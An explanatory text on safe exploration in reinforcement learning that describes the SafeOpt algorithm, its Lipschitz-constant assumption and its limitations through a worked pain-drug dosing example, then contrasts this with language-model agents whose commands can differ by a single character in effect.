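An agent that learns by acting can reduce its uncertainty only by trying actions, some of which may be dangerous. In Tomilin and colleagues' experiment, for example, agents exceeded their cost limit during training.

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues proposed in 2015, tries to avoid this. It looks for the best setting of a system without ever testing an unsafe one, so the number of failures it allows is zero, as *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021) explains. It makes two main assumptions, which *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) sets out:

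- The designer already knows at least one safe setting.
- She knows a limit *L* on how quickly safety can change from one setting to another, called a Lipschitz constant.

Suppose the agent is looking for the dose that best relieves a patient's pain, and the patient's mean blood pressure must not fall below *h* = 65. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses the measurements so far to estimate the blood pressure at each dose, with a range of uncertainty. The agent then repeats these steps:

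1. For each dose *x* that it counts as safe, take the lower end of the range, *l(x)*.
2. Add any dose *x′* that must also be safe, even if blood pressure changes as fast as *L* allows:

$$l(x) - L\,|x - x'| \ge h$$

3. Within this safe set, find the doses that might turn out to be the best, and those that might show further doses to be safe.
4. Test whichever of these doses it is most uncertain about.

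If 4 milligrams per hour is known to be safe and *L* is 10 units of blood pressure per milligram, the upper end of the safe set might grow like this:

| Dose tested | Lower estimate of blood pressure | Highest dose now in the safe set |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 85 | 6 |
| 6 | 80 | 7.5 |
| 7.5 | 71 | 8.1 |
| 8.1 | 67 | 8.3 |

In the top row, the estimate is 20 units above the limit, so the dose can rise by 20/10 = 2 milligrams. The steps get smaller as the blood pressure approaches 65.

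The size of the safe set depends heavily on *L*. If the designer set *L* at 2, the safe set would extend after a single test to 14 milligrams, a dose that might kill the patient. If she set *L* at 40, the set would extend only to 4.5 milligrams. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) points out that a value large enough to cover the worst case usually prevents the safe set from growing. It also criticises SafeOpt for expanding the set in every direction, even towards settings that the agent already knows are poor.

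*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) describes a version for drones that does not need *L*, which the designer would otherwise have to guess. It counts a setting as safe if the Gaussian process predicts that the drone is very likely to perform well enough with it. Safety then depends on the Gaussian process being a good model of the drone.

SafeOpt also can't cross a dangerous region to reach another safe one. If a robot is safe at slow and fast settings but falls at every setting in between, an agent that starts with a slow setting will never try a fast one. Researchers therefore compare such methods with the best setting an agent could reach safely from its starting point, as *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) does.

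For the pump, the patient's response would also have to stay the same between tests. If the drug builds up in the body, a dose that was safe in the morning may be dangerous by the evening. The method suits drug doses better than a language-model agent's actions, because similar doses usually have similar effects. A command that deletes one file may differ by a single character from one that deletes every file, so a safe result with one is no evidence that the other is safe.
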